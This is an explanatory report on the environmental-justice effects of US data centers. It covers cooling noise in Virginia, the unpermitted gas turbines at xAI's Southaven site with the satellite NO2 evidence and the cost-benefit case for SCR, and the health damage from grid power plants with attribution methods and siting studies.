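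Most complaints concern the steady sound of cooling equipment. JLARC reviewed measurements at Virginia data centers that had drawn complaints and found levels of 40 to 59 decibels, including traffic and other background sound. The limits for residential areas in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties are 55 or 60 decibels, so most of this noise is legal. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power can add noise day and night.

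Most noise limits also use A-weighted decibels, which give little weight to a low hum because people hear quiet low sounds less well. At 100 hertz, A-weighting subtracts about 19 decibels, so a 70-decibel hum measures 51 and complies with a limit of 55. Low sounds also pass through walls more easily than high ones, which may be why some residents hear the noise indoors. A county could set a second limit in C-weighted decibels, which subtract almost nothing at 100 hertz.

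Residents told JLARC about migraines, lost sleep and trouble concentrating, and some said they avoided their yards. The noise is too quiet to damage hearing. Research on road and aircraft noise links long-term exposure to poor sleep and heart disease, but it is uncertain how well those findings apply to a constant hum. Without peer-reviewed sound measurements at hyperscale sites, researchers can't compare the health of people exposed to more noise with that of people exposed to less.

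JLARC found noise complaints about at least 15 data center sites in Virginia, or 10% of those operating. More than 60% of data center properties are over 500 feet from the nearest land zoned for homes, but 29% are within 200 feet. The three counties have since tightened their rules, for example by requiring sound studies for new projects.

Such rules do less for people who already live beside a data center. A company that stays within the local noise limit has no duty to make its site quieter. Residents of Brook Haven, in Loudoun County, complained about noise from a data center in 2021, and work to reduce it finished in November 2023. In Prince William County, people in the Great Oak neighborhood reported a data center's noise to the police in May 2022. The noise had fallen by October 2024, but not enough to satisfy everyone.

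## Who breathes the exhaust of on-site gas turbines?

On-site gas turbines, unlike backup generators, can affect their neighbors day and night. The best evidence on who those neighbors are comes from Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines power the Colossus 2 data center just across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. Most of the people who live where these turbines raise NO2 levels are Black.

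### Why developers don't wait for the grid

Waiting for a grid connection is expensive because AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that Gaffney cites in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. At that rate, a 1,000 MW campus loses $800 million to $1 billion in revenue each month it sits idle.

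Small turbines can start much sooner. The most common model at Southaven is a simple-cycle turbine that sits on a trailer and generates 20 to 30 MW. Simple-cycle turbines release their hot exhaust straight into the air. A combined-cycle plant uses the heat from its exhaust to make more electricity, so it emits less per megawatt-hour. Qiang and colleagues note that simple-cycle turbines and piston engines make up nearly half of the equipment in US proposals for gas plants that would power data centers directly.

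### How a power plant can count as a "mobile source"

A company normally needs an air permit before building a large stationary source of pollution, such as a power plant. The threshold is the potential to emit 100 short tons (91 metric tons) of a pollutant such as NOx if the equipment ran all year, according to Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by Reuters. The public can comment during the permit process, and the permit can require equipment that cleans the exhaust. Trucks and other mobile sources don't need a permit for each place they operate.

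Mississippi's environmental regulator classified the Southaven turbines as mobile. In a letter of July 29, 2025, it accepted that a turbine on a trailer needs no air permit if it stays portable and leaves the site within 12 months. The limit applies to each turbine, so a site can keep running for much longer by bringing in new ones.

The EPA disagrees. In its January 2026 national standards for gas turbines, it wrote that exempting such machines "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all", as Simon (2026) reports in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*. But the same standards set looser limits for a new category of temporary turbines, partly because commenters had argued that SCR, which removes most NOx from exhaust, was too complex for turbines that companies need quickly and for a short time.

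The table compares these two sets of rules with the permit Mississippi approved in March 2026 for a permanent gas plant at the same site.

| | Mississippi's mobile exemption | Federal temporary category | Permanent plant at Southaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest stay | 12 months for each turbine | 24 months, counting replacements that do the same job | No limit |
| Air permit | Not needed | Needed if potential emissions are high enough | Needed |
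| NOx in the exhaust | No permit limit | Up to 25 parts per million for eligible new turbines | 2 parts per million |
| SCR | Optional | Optional | Required |

The January standards are a national rule, though the Center for Health Journalism described them as a ruling that the company behind Colossus had broken the law. A civil rights group has sued the company over the turbines, but the EPA has not.

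### From Memphis to Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began building its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in the spring of 2024. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that it stands in South Memphis next to historically Black neighborhoods. Formerly enslaved people founded one of them, Boxtown, after the Civil War. The area already had an oil refinery when xAI arrived, according to Oil & Gas Watch.

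In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center released thermal images that showed more than 30 turbines at Colossus 1, none of which had a permit. County officials maintained that the turbines didn't need one. In June, the NAACP and an environmental group announced that they intended to sue (Sainz, 2025). On July 2, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. The permit requires SCR and sets the same limit of 2 parts per million that now applies to the permanent plant in Southaven.

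Mississippi sent its letter about the Southaven turbines less than four weeks later. xAI had chosen the site of a former Duke Energy power plant, about 1.6 kilometers south of the Tennessee line. The first turbines arrived on August 1, 2025. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* lists 27 turbines by early January 2026, 60 by the end of June and 69 by July 15. By then, their total capacity was nearly 1,800 MW.

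In July 2026, Reuters reported that xAI had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2, about twice the 27 it had acknowledged. The inventory suggests that 27, the company's figure for January, was correct. The fleet then more than doubled in the spring, and there was no permit application from which the public could have learned this.

xAI did apply for a permit for the permanent plant, which will have 41 turbines. State regulators held one public hearing in Southaven, on February 17. The permit board approved the plant unanimously in March, according to Stribling's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. Opponents complained that the board met on Election Day, nearly three hours from Southaven (NAACP (2026)). xAI said it was "thrilled" with the decision (Oladimeji (2026)). When commenters raised the temporary turbines, regulators declined to consider them, since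 those turbines did not need a construction permit. The exemption therefore also kept the exhaust that people were already breathing out of the review.

The permanent plant's permit took about seven months. The temporary turbines will have been on the site for nearly two years by the deadline for removing the last of them. Supply problems have also delayed some of the permanent turbines, so waiting for a permit would not have been the only delay.

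### The lawsuit and the agreed orders

The NAACP sued xAI in federal court in April 2026, arguing that the company had built a power plant without a permit. The NAACP claims that the 27 turbines it knew of could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. It wants the court to order pollution controls and civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

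In June, the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok, which xAI trains at Colossus 2, was one of only four commercial frontier models able to support national security work. The US military had used Grok in the war with Iran, according to DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026). The data center's value doesn't explain why the turbines could not have SCR.

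On July 30, Mississippi and the company signed an agreed order stating that running the turbines without permits "has not violated Mississippi air permitting requirements". The order bars new turbines after July 15 and sets a shutdown date for each turbine. It lets 13 turbines stay beyond 12 months, although the state had earlier called the exemption "contingent" on that limit (News From The States). Environmental groups said the order would allow "illegal air pollution into communities" for another year (Memphis Flyer).

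All 13 have SCR, which makes them among the cleanest in the fleet, so letting them stay did less harm than letting others stay would have. But the order requires emissions tests only for the 14 turbines with SCR, not for the 55 without it, which emit nearly all of the NOx. An amended order from September 2026 requires the turbines with SCR to stop by the end of the year but allows most of the others to run until some time between March and July 2027. Qiang and colleagues calculate that the turbines still authorized in January 2027 will emit about 16% more NOx per unit of capacity than those authorized in December.

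On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case but not end it (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026)). On October 30, she denied xAI's request to dismiss it. xAI argued that it had relied on the state's letter, but Brown found that the letter did not bind the court and that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. The second ruling removes much of xAI's defense, but the court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law or what it would owe.

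The nearest neighbors often complain most about noise. Taylor Logsdon lives in Colonial Hills, a mixed-income Southaven neighborhood near the plant. She told Gaffney that the drone keeps her children awake, despite a $7 million sound wall. Her husband earns $21 an hour, and she doubts they could afford to move. Southaven residents have filed a proposed class action over the noise and their home values (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). The companies say several of the claims rest on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

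### What the satellites measured

The fleet's hourly emissions are not published, and there is no official NO2 monitor nearby. The nearest recently active monitor is 25 kilometers away in Tennessee, and as of May it had reported no data for 2026. Qiang and colleagues therefore used satellite data.

A satellite counts the NO2 molecules in a column of air from the ground up through the lower atmosphere. The researchers mainly used TEMPO, an instrument that scans North America every hour of daylight. They took the average NO2 column within 5 kilometers of the turbines and subtracted the average for a reference area 10 to 20 kilometers away. They weighted the reference area to resemble the area near the turbines in traffic, land use and earlier NO2 levels. The difference, *E*, is how much more NO2 there is near the turbines than in similar places around them.

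They then matched each afternoon scan in 2026 with scans from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025, which removes the effects of season and time of day. The change is

*D* = *E*(2026) − ½ [*E*(2024) + *E*(2025)]

From April to July, *D* was 1.10 quadrillion (10¹⁵) molecules per square centimeter, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.66. The average column near the site in the two earlier years was 2.24 quadrillion, so NO2 rose by about 49%. In August and September, the increase was 2.69 quadrillion, more than twice as large.

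An increase after the turbines arrived could still be a coincidence, so the researchers tested other explanations:

- **Ordinary variation.** They used a second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations. For each one, they divided the change in 2026 by a measure of how much NO2 there usually varies and how uncertain the reading is. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82.
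- **Timing.** NO2 near the site did not change clearly between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025, before the turbines came. In 2026, it rose as the fleet grew. Each additional 100 MW of turbines without SCR went with an increase of 0.16 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter.
- **Wind.** The added NO2 formed a band downwind of the turbines. When the researchers lined up the scans from all three years using the 2026 winds, the gap between the downwind and upwind sides grew by 1.51. With the winds of 2024 or 2025, it grew by only 0.06 or 0.25.
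- **Other sources.** Two older power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the increase. Construction is also an unlikely cause, because NO2 did not rise at Southaven while crews were working there before the turbines arrived.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the turbines caused the increase, but weaker evidence of how much NO2 people breathe. The 49% rise in the column may not match the rise at ground level, and the readings cover only noon to 4 p.m. The satellite's pixels are also several kilometers long, which blurs the edge of the affected area. A few ground monitors in southern Memphis would resolve much of the uncertainty about exposure.

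### Who lives in the hotspot

Qiang and colleagues defined a hotspot as the area where the average increase from April to September was at least 0.5 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter. About 116,000 people live there, including 30,000 children, and about two-thirds of all residents are in Tennessee. Because the satellite data are uncertain, the total population could be anywhere from 103,000 to 138,000.

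| Area | Black residents | Residents below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| DeSoto County, Mississippi (the host county) | 33% | 10% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | 52% | 18% |
| The whole hotspot | 76% | 27% |
| The Tennessee side of the hotspot | 93% | – |

In the host county, a third of residents are Black and one in ten is poor. In the hotspot, the Black share is more than twice as high and the poverty rate is nearly three times as high, so a study that used only the host county would understate both. Most of the difference comes from the Tennessee side of the hotspot, which is 93% Black. The figures in the table imply that the Mississippi side is about 44% Black, which is still above the county average.

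Reuters got almost the same result by looking at residents within five miles (8 kilometers) of the turbines. About 46% of those on the Mississippi side and 94% of those on the Tennessee side are Black, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. The agreement suggests that a simple circle can work well for estimating who is exposed to NO2 from a large source, even when county-wide data do not.

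Many of these residents were already in poor health. Reuters found that estimated asthma rates were above the county level in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles. The turbines are too new to have caused the higher rates, but people with asthma are more sensitive to NO2. Nobody has yet measured whether asthma attacks have increased since the turbines started.

National siting studies could easily miss a case like this one. Colossus 2 is in a Memphis tract, but its turbines are at a separate site in Mississippi, so a list of data centers would not necessarily include them. A list of power plants might omit them too, because Mississippi does not treat them as a power plant. The state also left the turbines out of its plan for keeping ozone in DeSoto County within the legal limit.

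### Where the particles go

To estimate the harm from the fine particles that NOx forms downwind, the researchers first estimated how much NOx the fleet emits. They combined the list of turbines with typical emissions for each model and the hours each turbine ran in June 2026, and got 216 kilograms an hour, or about 1,900 metric tons a year.

Reuters calculated that 30 of the turbines alone could emit nearly 2,500 short tons of NOx a year (about 2,270 metric tons) if they ran continuously at 80% of capacity. A researcher told Reuters that this would put the site among the 25 gas plants that emit the most NOx in the country. But that ranking compares what the turbines could emit with what other plants actually emitted. The lower estimate from Qiang and colleagues is a better guide to what people breathe, and it is still about five times what the permanent plant's permit allows its turbines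 to emit in a year.

At that rate, the particles would cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, according to the air quality model InMAP. The researchers value this harm at $49 million. About 82% of the deaths would occur outside Mississippi, which authorized the turbines. Tennessee would have 35% of the deaths (about 1.5 a year), Mississippi 18% (0.8), and other states the remaining 47% (2.0).

Who breathes the exhaust depends on the pollutant. NO2 mainly reaches the Black neighborhoods of southern Memphis and the part of Southaven nearest the plant. The particles reach a much larger population, whose racial makeup is probably closer to that of the country as a whole. Half of the deaths occur among the few million people within about 150 kilometers and the other half among hundreds of millions, so a person near the site faces a much higher risk than a person far away.

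The estimate of 4.4 deaths is more uncertain than the satellite results. A second model gives 6.0, and InMAP gives 8.5 with results from a newer health study. All three estimates leave out particles emitted directly in the exhaust, the effects of ozone, and the direct effects of NO2, such as childhood asthma. The NO2 effects would fall mostly on residents of the hotspot, so the estimate of deaths understates their share of the harm.

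Connecting Colossus 2 to the grid would avoid adding so much NO2 in one part of Memphis, but it would shift harm elsewhere. For each megawatt-hour, NOx from the turbine fleet does about 3.6 times as much damage as NOx from the region's power plants. But some of those plants burn coal, which also emits sulfur dioxide and particles. When these are included, the turbines and the grid do about the same total damage per megawatt-hour. Grid power would spread that damage among people near and downwind of many plants.

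### Why most of the turbines lack SCR

Turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) would do less damage than the grid. The 14 turbines with SCR at Southaven emit about 0.04 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.46 for the rest of the fleet, which uses water injection to cool the flame. The turbines without SCR produced 78% of the fleet's electricity from April to July and about 98% of its NOx. Adding SCR to them would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

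SCR also works on trailer-mounted turbines. Seven of the first eight turbines to reach Southaven had it, which weakens the argument that it is too complex for a quick start. Cost is a better explanation for leaving it out, because most of the expense is upfront, while the benefits build up over years.

A simplified example gives results close to the researchers'. Suppose SCR costs $100 to install on a new turbine and $5 a year to run, and it prevents $20 of health damage a year. At a discount rate of 7%, a benefit a year from now is worth about 7% less than the same benefit today, and later benefits are worth even less. The table adds up the discounted amounts.

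| Years in use | Damage prevented | Cost | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19 | $105 | $0.18 |
| 2 | $36 | $109 | $0.33 |
| 10 | $140 | $135 | $1.04 |
| 30 | $248 | $162 | $1.53 |

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the benefits of SCR are 0.18 times its cost over one year, 0.33 to 0.34 times over two years, and 1.49 to 1.62 times over 30 years. The benefits exceed the cost after 9 to 10 years. A regulator would therefore require SCR if they considered a turbine's whole working life, but would conclude that it is a waste of money if they considered only the turbine's one- or two-year stay.

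If Mississippi counted only the damage within its own borders, the benefits of SCR over 30 years would be 0.27 to 0.29 times its cost. SCR passes the cost-benefit test only if the analysis counts the damage in every state and covers more than one year.

The result depends on turbines staying in use for decades, and there is good evidence that they do. The company that leases turbines to xAI spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts. In 2017, South Australia built an emergency power plant with nine turbines of the type most common at Southaven. By 2022, the turbines had moved to two other power stations under 25-year leases. The benefits would be smaller if a turbine later moved to a remote area or ran less often.

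SCR releases a little unreacted ammonia, which forms particles of its own. Counting these particles lowers the 30-year ratio to between 1.20 and 1.47. Adding the benefits of less ozone, and assuming no ammonia leaks, raises it to between 1.81 and 1.98. None of the alternatives the researchers report makes SCR worthwhile over one or two years.

A turbine that starts out without SCR may never get it. Adding it later costs more and pays off only after 12 to 14 years, so operators are likely to decide against it at each new site. The researchers therefore recommend standards that apply to the turbine wherever it goes, as engine standards do for trucks. The EPA sent a proposed rule for portable turbines to the White House for review in October 2026. In the meantime, running the cleanest turbines first would prevent 20% to 34% of the deaths without any new equipment.

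### Other on-site fleets

On-site turbines can pollute much less, as they do at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where most residents are white. In tests, seven turbines there, all with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), emitted about 0.02 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, less than a twentieth of the rate for the Southaven turbines without SCR.

Other large on-site projects are also in mostly white places, including Fermi America's Project Matador in Carson County, Texas, which has about 6,000 residents, and the Socrates gas plants in Licking County, Ohio. Southaven is therefore strong evidence of how one fleet affected its neighbors, but it does little to show that developers generally put turbines near Black neighborhoods. County figures are a rough guide for these projects too, since DeSoto County's figures would not have shown the Southaven hotspot.

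Other on-site projects probably also harm many people outside the state that permits them. Qiang and colleagues estimated the effects of running a fleet like Southaven's at several of these projects, some of them 125 to 200 kilometers from the nearest state line. At most about half of the damage from particles would occur in the host state.

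## Who lives with the power plants that supply data centers from a distance?

Most of the estimated health damage from US data centers comes from power plants on the grid, not from on-site diesel generators. Some of the heaviest damage per household is in West Virginia, which is about 90% white and poorer than the country as a whole, but the counties with the largest total damage are in big cities. None of the three main national estimates breaks the damage down by race or income, so the evidence comes mostly from older research on who lives near power plants.

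### How demand at a data center becomes pollution elsewhere

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. When a data center draws more power, the grid operator calls on plants with spare capacity, generally the cheapest first. Nuclear plants, wind farms and solar farms usually already produce all they can, so the extra power comes mostly from gas and coal.

*One number per hour is not enough* (Shi and Yan, 2026) models which power plants would respond to a larger load on PJM, the grid that serves Virginia, based on how 682 fossil-fuel units ran in each hour of 2025. At 9 a.m. on January 20, the next unit in line burned coal but had only 47.5 MW to spare. A data center that added 100 MW would have drawn the other 52.5 MW from a gas plant. The coal unit emitted 0.96 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and the gas plant 0.40, so the added load would have caused an average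 of about 0.66 tons per megawatt-hour.

That hour was fairly typical. Added demand caused an average of 0.65 tons per megawatt-hour in January and 0.69 in July. These marginal rates are higher than the average for all electricity in the region, about 0.35 tons, because that average includes nuclear and renewable plants, whose output does not rise with new demand.

The two rates lead to two ways of assigning pollution to a data center. Average attribution divides all of a region's pollution among its customers in proportion to the electricity they use. Marginal attribution assigns a customer the pollution that would not occur without its demand. In the hypothetical region below, a new data center uses 100 MWh in an hour, and coal plants supply 45 MWh of that.

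| | Coal | Gas | Nuclear and renewables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output before the data center opens (MWh) | 150 | 400 | 450 |
| Output afterward (MWh) | 195 | 455 | 450 |
| Data center's share, average attribution (MWh) | 18 | 41 | 41 |
| Data center's share, marginal attribution (MWh) | 45 | 55 | 0 |

Average attribution assigns the data center one eleventh of the output of each power source, since it uses 100 of the region's 1,100 MWh. Its share of coal power is therefore 18 MWh, although coal plants produced 45 MWh more because of it. The other 27 MWh are attributed to homes and businesses whose demand did not change.

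*Retail electricity costs and emissions incentives are misaligned* (2025) explains that average emissions rates are appropriate for existing customers with steady demand, and marginal rates for decisions such as where to locate new demand. Marginal rates are harder to estimate, though. Shi and Yan's model, which ignores transmission limits, has coal at the margin in 45% to 49% of hours in January and July. In PJM's published rates for Ashburn, Virginia, coal is at the margin only 21% to 28% of the time, so the model probably overstates how much coal power a data center causes. The model also covers only carbon dioxide. PJM's *Emissions* graphs also show marginal rates for NOx and sulfur dioxide, which matter more for health.

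### What the pollution costs in health

Han and colleagues used average attribution for their national estimate. They divided the country into 14 grid regions and calculated what share of each region's electricity data centers used. They then assigned data centers the same share of the emissions from every power plant in the region and ran the results through COBRA, the EPA screening model they also used for Virginia's diesel generators.

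| | Electricity use (million MWh) | Deaths a year | Health costs a year | Cost per US household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 433 | $6.7 billion | $47 |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 | $11.7 billion | $79 |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 | $20.9 billion | $142 |

Power plants account for about 92% of the cost in all three rows, and backup generators for the rest. The estimate for 2023 ranges from 320 to 546 deaths, depending on which health study the model uses. Data centers caused about 1.3% of the health costs of all stationary fuel burning in the country that year, including factories and wood stoves.

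The cost of the power plants' pollution is about $35 per megawatt-hour in 2023 and $33 in both projections for 2028, so nearly all of the projected growth in total cost comes from data centers using more electricity. But the model's emissions data reflect regulations as of May 2018, and actual emissions have changed quickly since then. Power plants released 28% less sulfur dioxide in 2024 than in 2022, according to ERM's *Benchmarking Air Emissions of the 100 Largest Electric Power Producers* (2025). The model also can't account for plants that utilities have since decided to build or keep open.

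The damage varies widely by county. In the worst-affected county, the cost per household in 2023 was roughly $330, about seven times the national average and about 200 times the cost in the least affected county, where it was less than $2.

### West Virginia's coal and Virginia's data centers

Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the state's coal plants, which supply electricity to data centers in neighboring Virginia. Coal plants emit sulfur dioxide, which forms fine particles downwind. Gas plants emit very little sulfur dioxide because the gas they burn contains almost no sulfur.

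Virginia's data centers affect two different populations. The exhaust from their diesel generators costs the most per household in rich, racially mixed suburbs of Washington such as Fairfax City. The pollution from the power plants heavily affects West Virginia, where the median household income is about a quarter below the national figure. West Virginians also have no vote on zoning for data centers in Virginia.

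However, average attribution links the two states only loosely, because it does not trace electricity from a particular coal plant to a particular data center. In the same paper, training a large AI model in either Henrico, Virginia, or New Albany, Ohio, causes an estimated $1.61 million in health costs, because the two places share a grid region. The method therefore assigns data centers in Ohio as much responsibility for West Virginia's coal smoke, per megawatt-hour, as those in Virginia.

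The method also makes the map of data center damage resemble the map of power plant damage, because it assigns data centers the same share of every plant's emissions within a region. Han and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the two, much of which follows from this assumption. The high costs in West Virginia therefore mainly show that people there breathe a lot of power plant pollution. Marginal attribution could assign data centers a larger share of that pollution, because coal plants in PJM respond to new demand.

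### Why another estimate is nearly four times as large

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated that data centers' electricity use caused $24.6 billion in damage in 2025. This is much larger than Han and colleagues' $6.7 billion because it includes greenhouse gases. Without greenhouse gases, Muller's figure is smaller than theirs, even though it covers 42% more electricity.

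| | Han and colleagues, 2023 | Muller, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (million MWh) | 176 | 251 |
| Air pollution from power plants | $6.2 billion | $4.6 billion |
| The same, per MWh | $35 | $18 |
| Backup generators | $0.5 billion | Not included |
| Greenhouse gases | Not included | $20.0 billion |

Climate damage falls on people all over the world, mostly in the future, so it is a poor measure of the harm to a power plant's neighbors. It also depends heavily on the price placed on a ton of carbon dioxide. Muller used about $190. At $50, an earlier federal figure, the total falls to $9.9 billion.

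The remaining gap comes partly from how the researchers valued a death. Muller used about $10 million, so $4.6 billion implies roughly 460 deaths. Han and colleagues estimated $6.2 billion in health costs and 401 deaths, or about $15 million per death, but some of that is the cost of asthma and other illnesses, which Muller left out to avoid counting the same harm twice. The two estimates of deaths per megawatt-hour differ by only about a quarter, which is fairly close given that the researchers used different air quality models, emissions data and years.

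Neither total measures AI alone. Muller's data include 121 cryptocurrency mines, which use a fifth of the electricity and cause a quarter of the damage. Muller attributes about $3.7 billion of the total to AI, assuming that AI uses 15% of data center electricity.

Muller also mapped the damage from the air pollution by county. The totals are highest in large cities, including Houston, Dallas, Chicago, Pittsburgh and Detroit. This is consistent with the high costs per household in West Virginia, because a small increase in fine particles over millions of people can cause more deaths in total than a larger increase over a rural county, even though each rural resident faces a greater risk.

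### Scale and location

If some grids are much dirtier than others, pollution could grow because companies build more data centers or because they build them in worse places. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues separated the two effects with marginal pollution rates for 13 grid regions:

Δ*E* = Σ *φⱼ δ̄ⱼ* Δ*Q* + Σ *φⱼ Q̄* Δ*δⱼ*

Here *E* is the total pollution from data centers and *Q* is their total electricity use. For each data center *j*, *δⱼ* is its share of that electricity and *φⱼ* is the pollution per megawatt-hour on its grid. The symbol Δ means the change over the period, and a bar means the average of the first and last years. The first sum is the effect of scale, with the locations held at their average mix, and the second is the effect of location, with total electricity use held at its average.

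Suppose there are only two regions, and each megawatt-hour causes $5 of health damage in one and $15 in the other. In the first year, data centers use 100 million MWh, half in each region, and cause $1 billion of damage. By the last year, they use 900 million MWh, 55% of it in the dirtier region, and damage has risen by $8.45 billion to $9.45 billion. Average damage per megawatt-hour rises from $10 to $10.50 because of the shift toward the dirtier region. The scale effect is the 800 million MWh increase in use times the midpoint of those two averages, $10.25, or $8.2 billion. The location effect is the $0.50 rise times the average use in the two years, 500 million MWh, or $0.25 billion. Scale therefore accounts for 97% of the growth in damage and location for 3%.

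Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found nearly the same split for 2024 to 2030, assuming developers build everything they have announced. Scale accounts for about 97% of the growth in both carbon emissions and local air pollution damage. Between 2010 and 2025, changes in location reduced the damage from local air pollution by about 12%. The projected total is less reliable than the split. The working paper says emissions would rise about 61-fold from 2024 to 2030, but its own figures for electricity use rise only about ninefold from 2025 to 2030.

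The formula does not support the researchers' conclusion that policies to steer data centers toward cleaner grids would do little to reduce total pollution. It measures only the effect of the small change in location that developers have announced, and a government might require a larger one. In the two-region example, putting every data center in the cleaner region would cut the final damage from $9.45 billion to $4.5 billion. The actual regional rates vary even more, from about $4 to $17 per megawatt-hour. A cleaner grid might not have room for so many data centers, and serving them could require dirtier plants, but the 3% figure does not measure these practical limits.

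Han and colleagues simulated a more modest change, moving computing work among one technology company's 13 US sites and letting each use up to 50% more electricity than usual. Choosing sites to minimize health damage reduced that damage by 26%, from $393 million to $290 million a year. Choosing them to minimize carbon emissions increased health damage by 3%, because pollution from the grids with the lowest carbon emissions did not always harm the fewest people.

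Moving the work also changes who is harmed. Training one large model in Altoona, Iowa, causes an estimated $2.5 million in health costs, compared with $0.5 million in Fort Worth, Texas. Moving the training to Texas would greatly reduce the total, but people downwind of Texas power plants would bear the remaining costs. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues note that their estimates do not show which communities are harmed, so their finding that host neighborhoods have above-average incomes applies to the people beside the data centers, not to those who breathe the power plants' exhaust.

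### Where the new gas plants are going

Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, counts 189 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in development to supply US data centers directly (Martos, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, 2026). The figure was 97 gigawatts at the end of 2025 (Down To Earth, *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*, 2026). Texas has 77 of the 189 gigawatts.

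Only 16.9 gigawatts, or 9%, were under construction by mid-2026. At the rate in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026), that could still power almost 13 million homes. Much of the rest may never open. More than half of the projects have no named turbine or engine manufacturer, and nearly a quarter of the planned projects have no start year. Martos said it was "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals were realistic.

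The count covers plants whose main purpose is to supply data centers, including on-site turbines like those at Southaven. It leaves out most of the plants that utilities are adding to the grid to meet the demand they expect from data centers. Those plants are part of another 189 gigawatts of gas capacity in development nationwide, and a simple count can't separate them from plants utilities would have built anyway.

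Power plants can be far from the data centers they supply. In August 2025, Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants that Entergy proposed mainly to serve Meta's campus in Richland Parish, in the state's rural northeast. Two are planned near the campus and the third in St. Charles Parish, near New Orleans. Later that year, Virginia regulators approved a 944 MW gas plant in Chesterfield County, south of Richmond and well over 100 kilometers from Loudoun County's data centers. In December, Georgia regulators approved about 10 gigawatts of new capacity, much of it gas, largely to meet expected demand from data centers.

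Some developers are reusing old industrial sites, which often already have large grid connections. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list up to 4.5 gigawatts of gas capacity at a former coal plant in Homer City, Pennsylvania, and 9.2 gigawatts at a former federal site near Portsmouth, Ohio. Both are in rural Appalachian counties where about nine in ten residents are white, and the Ohio county has long had a poverty rate well above the national average. At Homer City, the people who lived near the old coal plant will be the new plant's nearest neighbors, although gas is much cleaner than coal.

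### Coal plants that stay open

Han and colleagues report that growing demand from data centers is also delaying the closure of coal plants in some regions. They cite research attributing 460,000 US deaths between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal plants, so a delay of a few years can do considerable harm.

In Omaha, Nebraska, the public utility planned to stop burning coal at its North Omaha plant in 2023. It postponed this to 2026 because replacement gas plants were late and demand was growing, much of it from data centers. Many of the people who live near the plant are Black. This is the reverse of the West Virginia case, so people who live near coal plants are hard to describe as a single group.

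Average attribution works poorly for such plants. If pollution from a coal plant causes 50 deaths a year and data centers use 10% of the region's electricity, average attribution assigns five of those deaths to data centers. But if the plant would have closed without their demand, data centers are responsible for all 50, minus any deaths a replacement plant would have caused. Hourly marginal rates can miss this too, because they show which existing plants respond to a change in demand, not which plants were built or kept open to meet it.

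### Who lives near power plants

Declet-Barreto, Rosenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental justice and power plant emissions*, studied 310 generating units in ten states from Maryland to Maine. They measured the distance from the center of each census tract to the nearest plant and compared the share of each group living within a given distance. The share was up to 23.5% higher for people of color than for white people, with the widest gap at about 10 kilometers. It was up to 15.3% higher for people in poverty than for everyone else, with the widest gap at about 8 kilometers.

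The tracts that contained the plants, however, did not have significantly higher poverty rates or larger shares of people of color than other tracts. Studies of hazardous waste sites found the same difference between results based on host tracts and results based on distance. A study that looked only at host tracts would have concluded that power plants in the Northeast were not unequally located.

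The researchers also compared fuel use in two groups of host tracts. The first group averaged 66% people of color and 19% in poverty, and the second averaged 16% people of color and 11% in poverty. Coal units made up a larger share of the plants in the second group than in the first in every year studied between 1995 and 2015. As gas replaced coal, generation roughly doubled in the first group and rose by about a quarter in the second. The shift cut total pollution but moved more of the region's power generation into poorer communities of color.

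This evidence is a limited guide to the plants that supply data centers. The Northeast is densely populated, while Texas has far more of the planned gas capacity, often in thinly populated places. The study also measured how close people lived to the plants, not how much pollution reached them. The two can differ because tall smokestacks can carry exhaust over the nearest homes.

The study provides little information about rural poverty, because the researchers could not compare cities with the countryside and did not treat poor white communities as a separate group. They grouped places by race and poverty combined, so a poor, mostly white coal town could fall into the second group with much richer places. The larger share of coal units in that group therefore does not mean that the people living near them were well off.

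## Whose water do data centers use?

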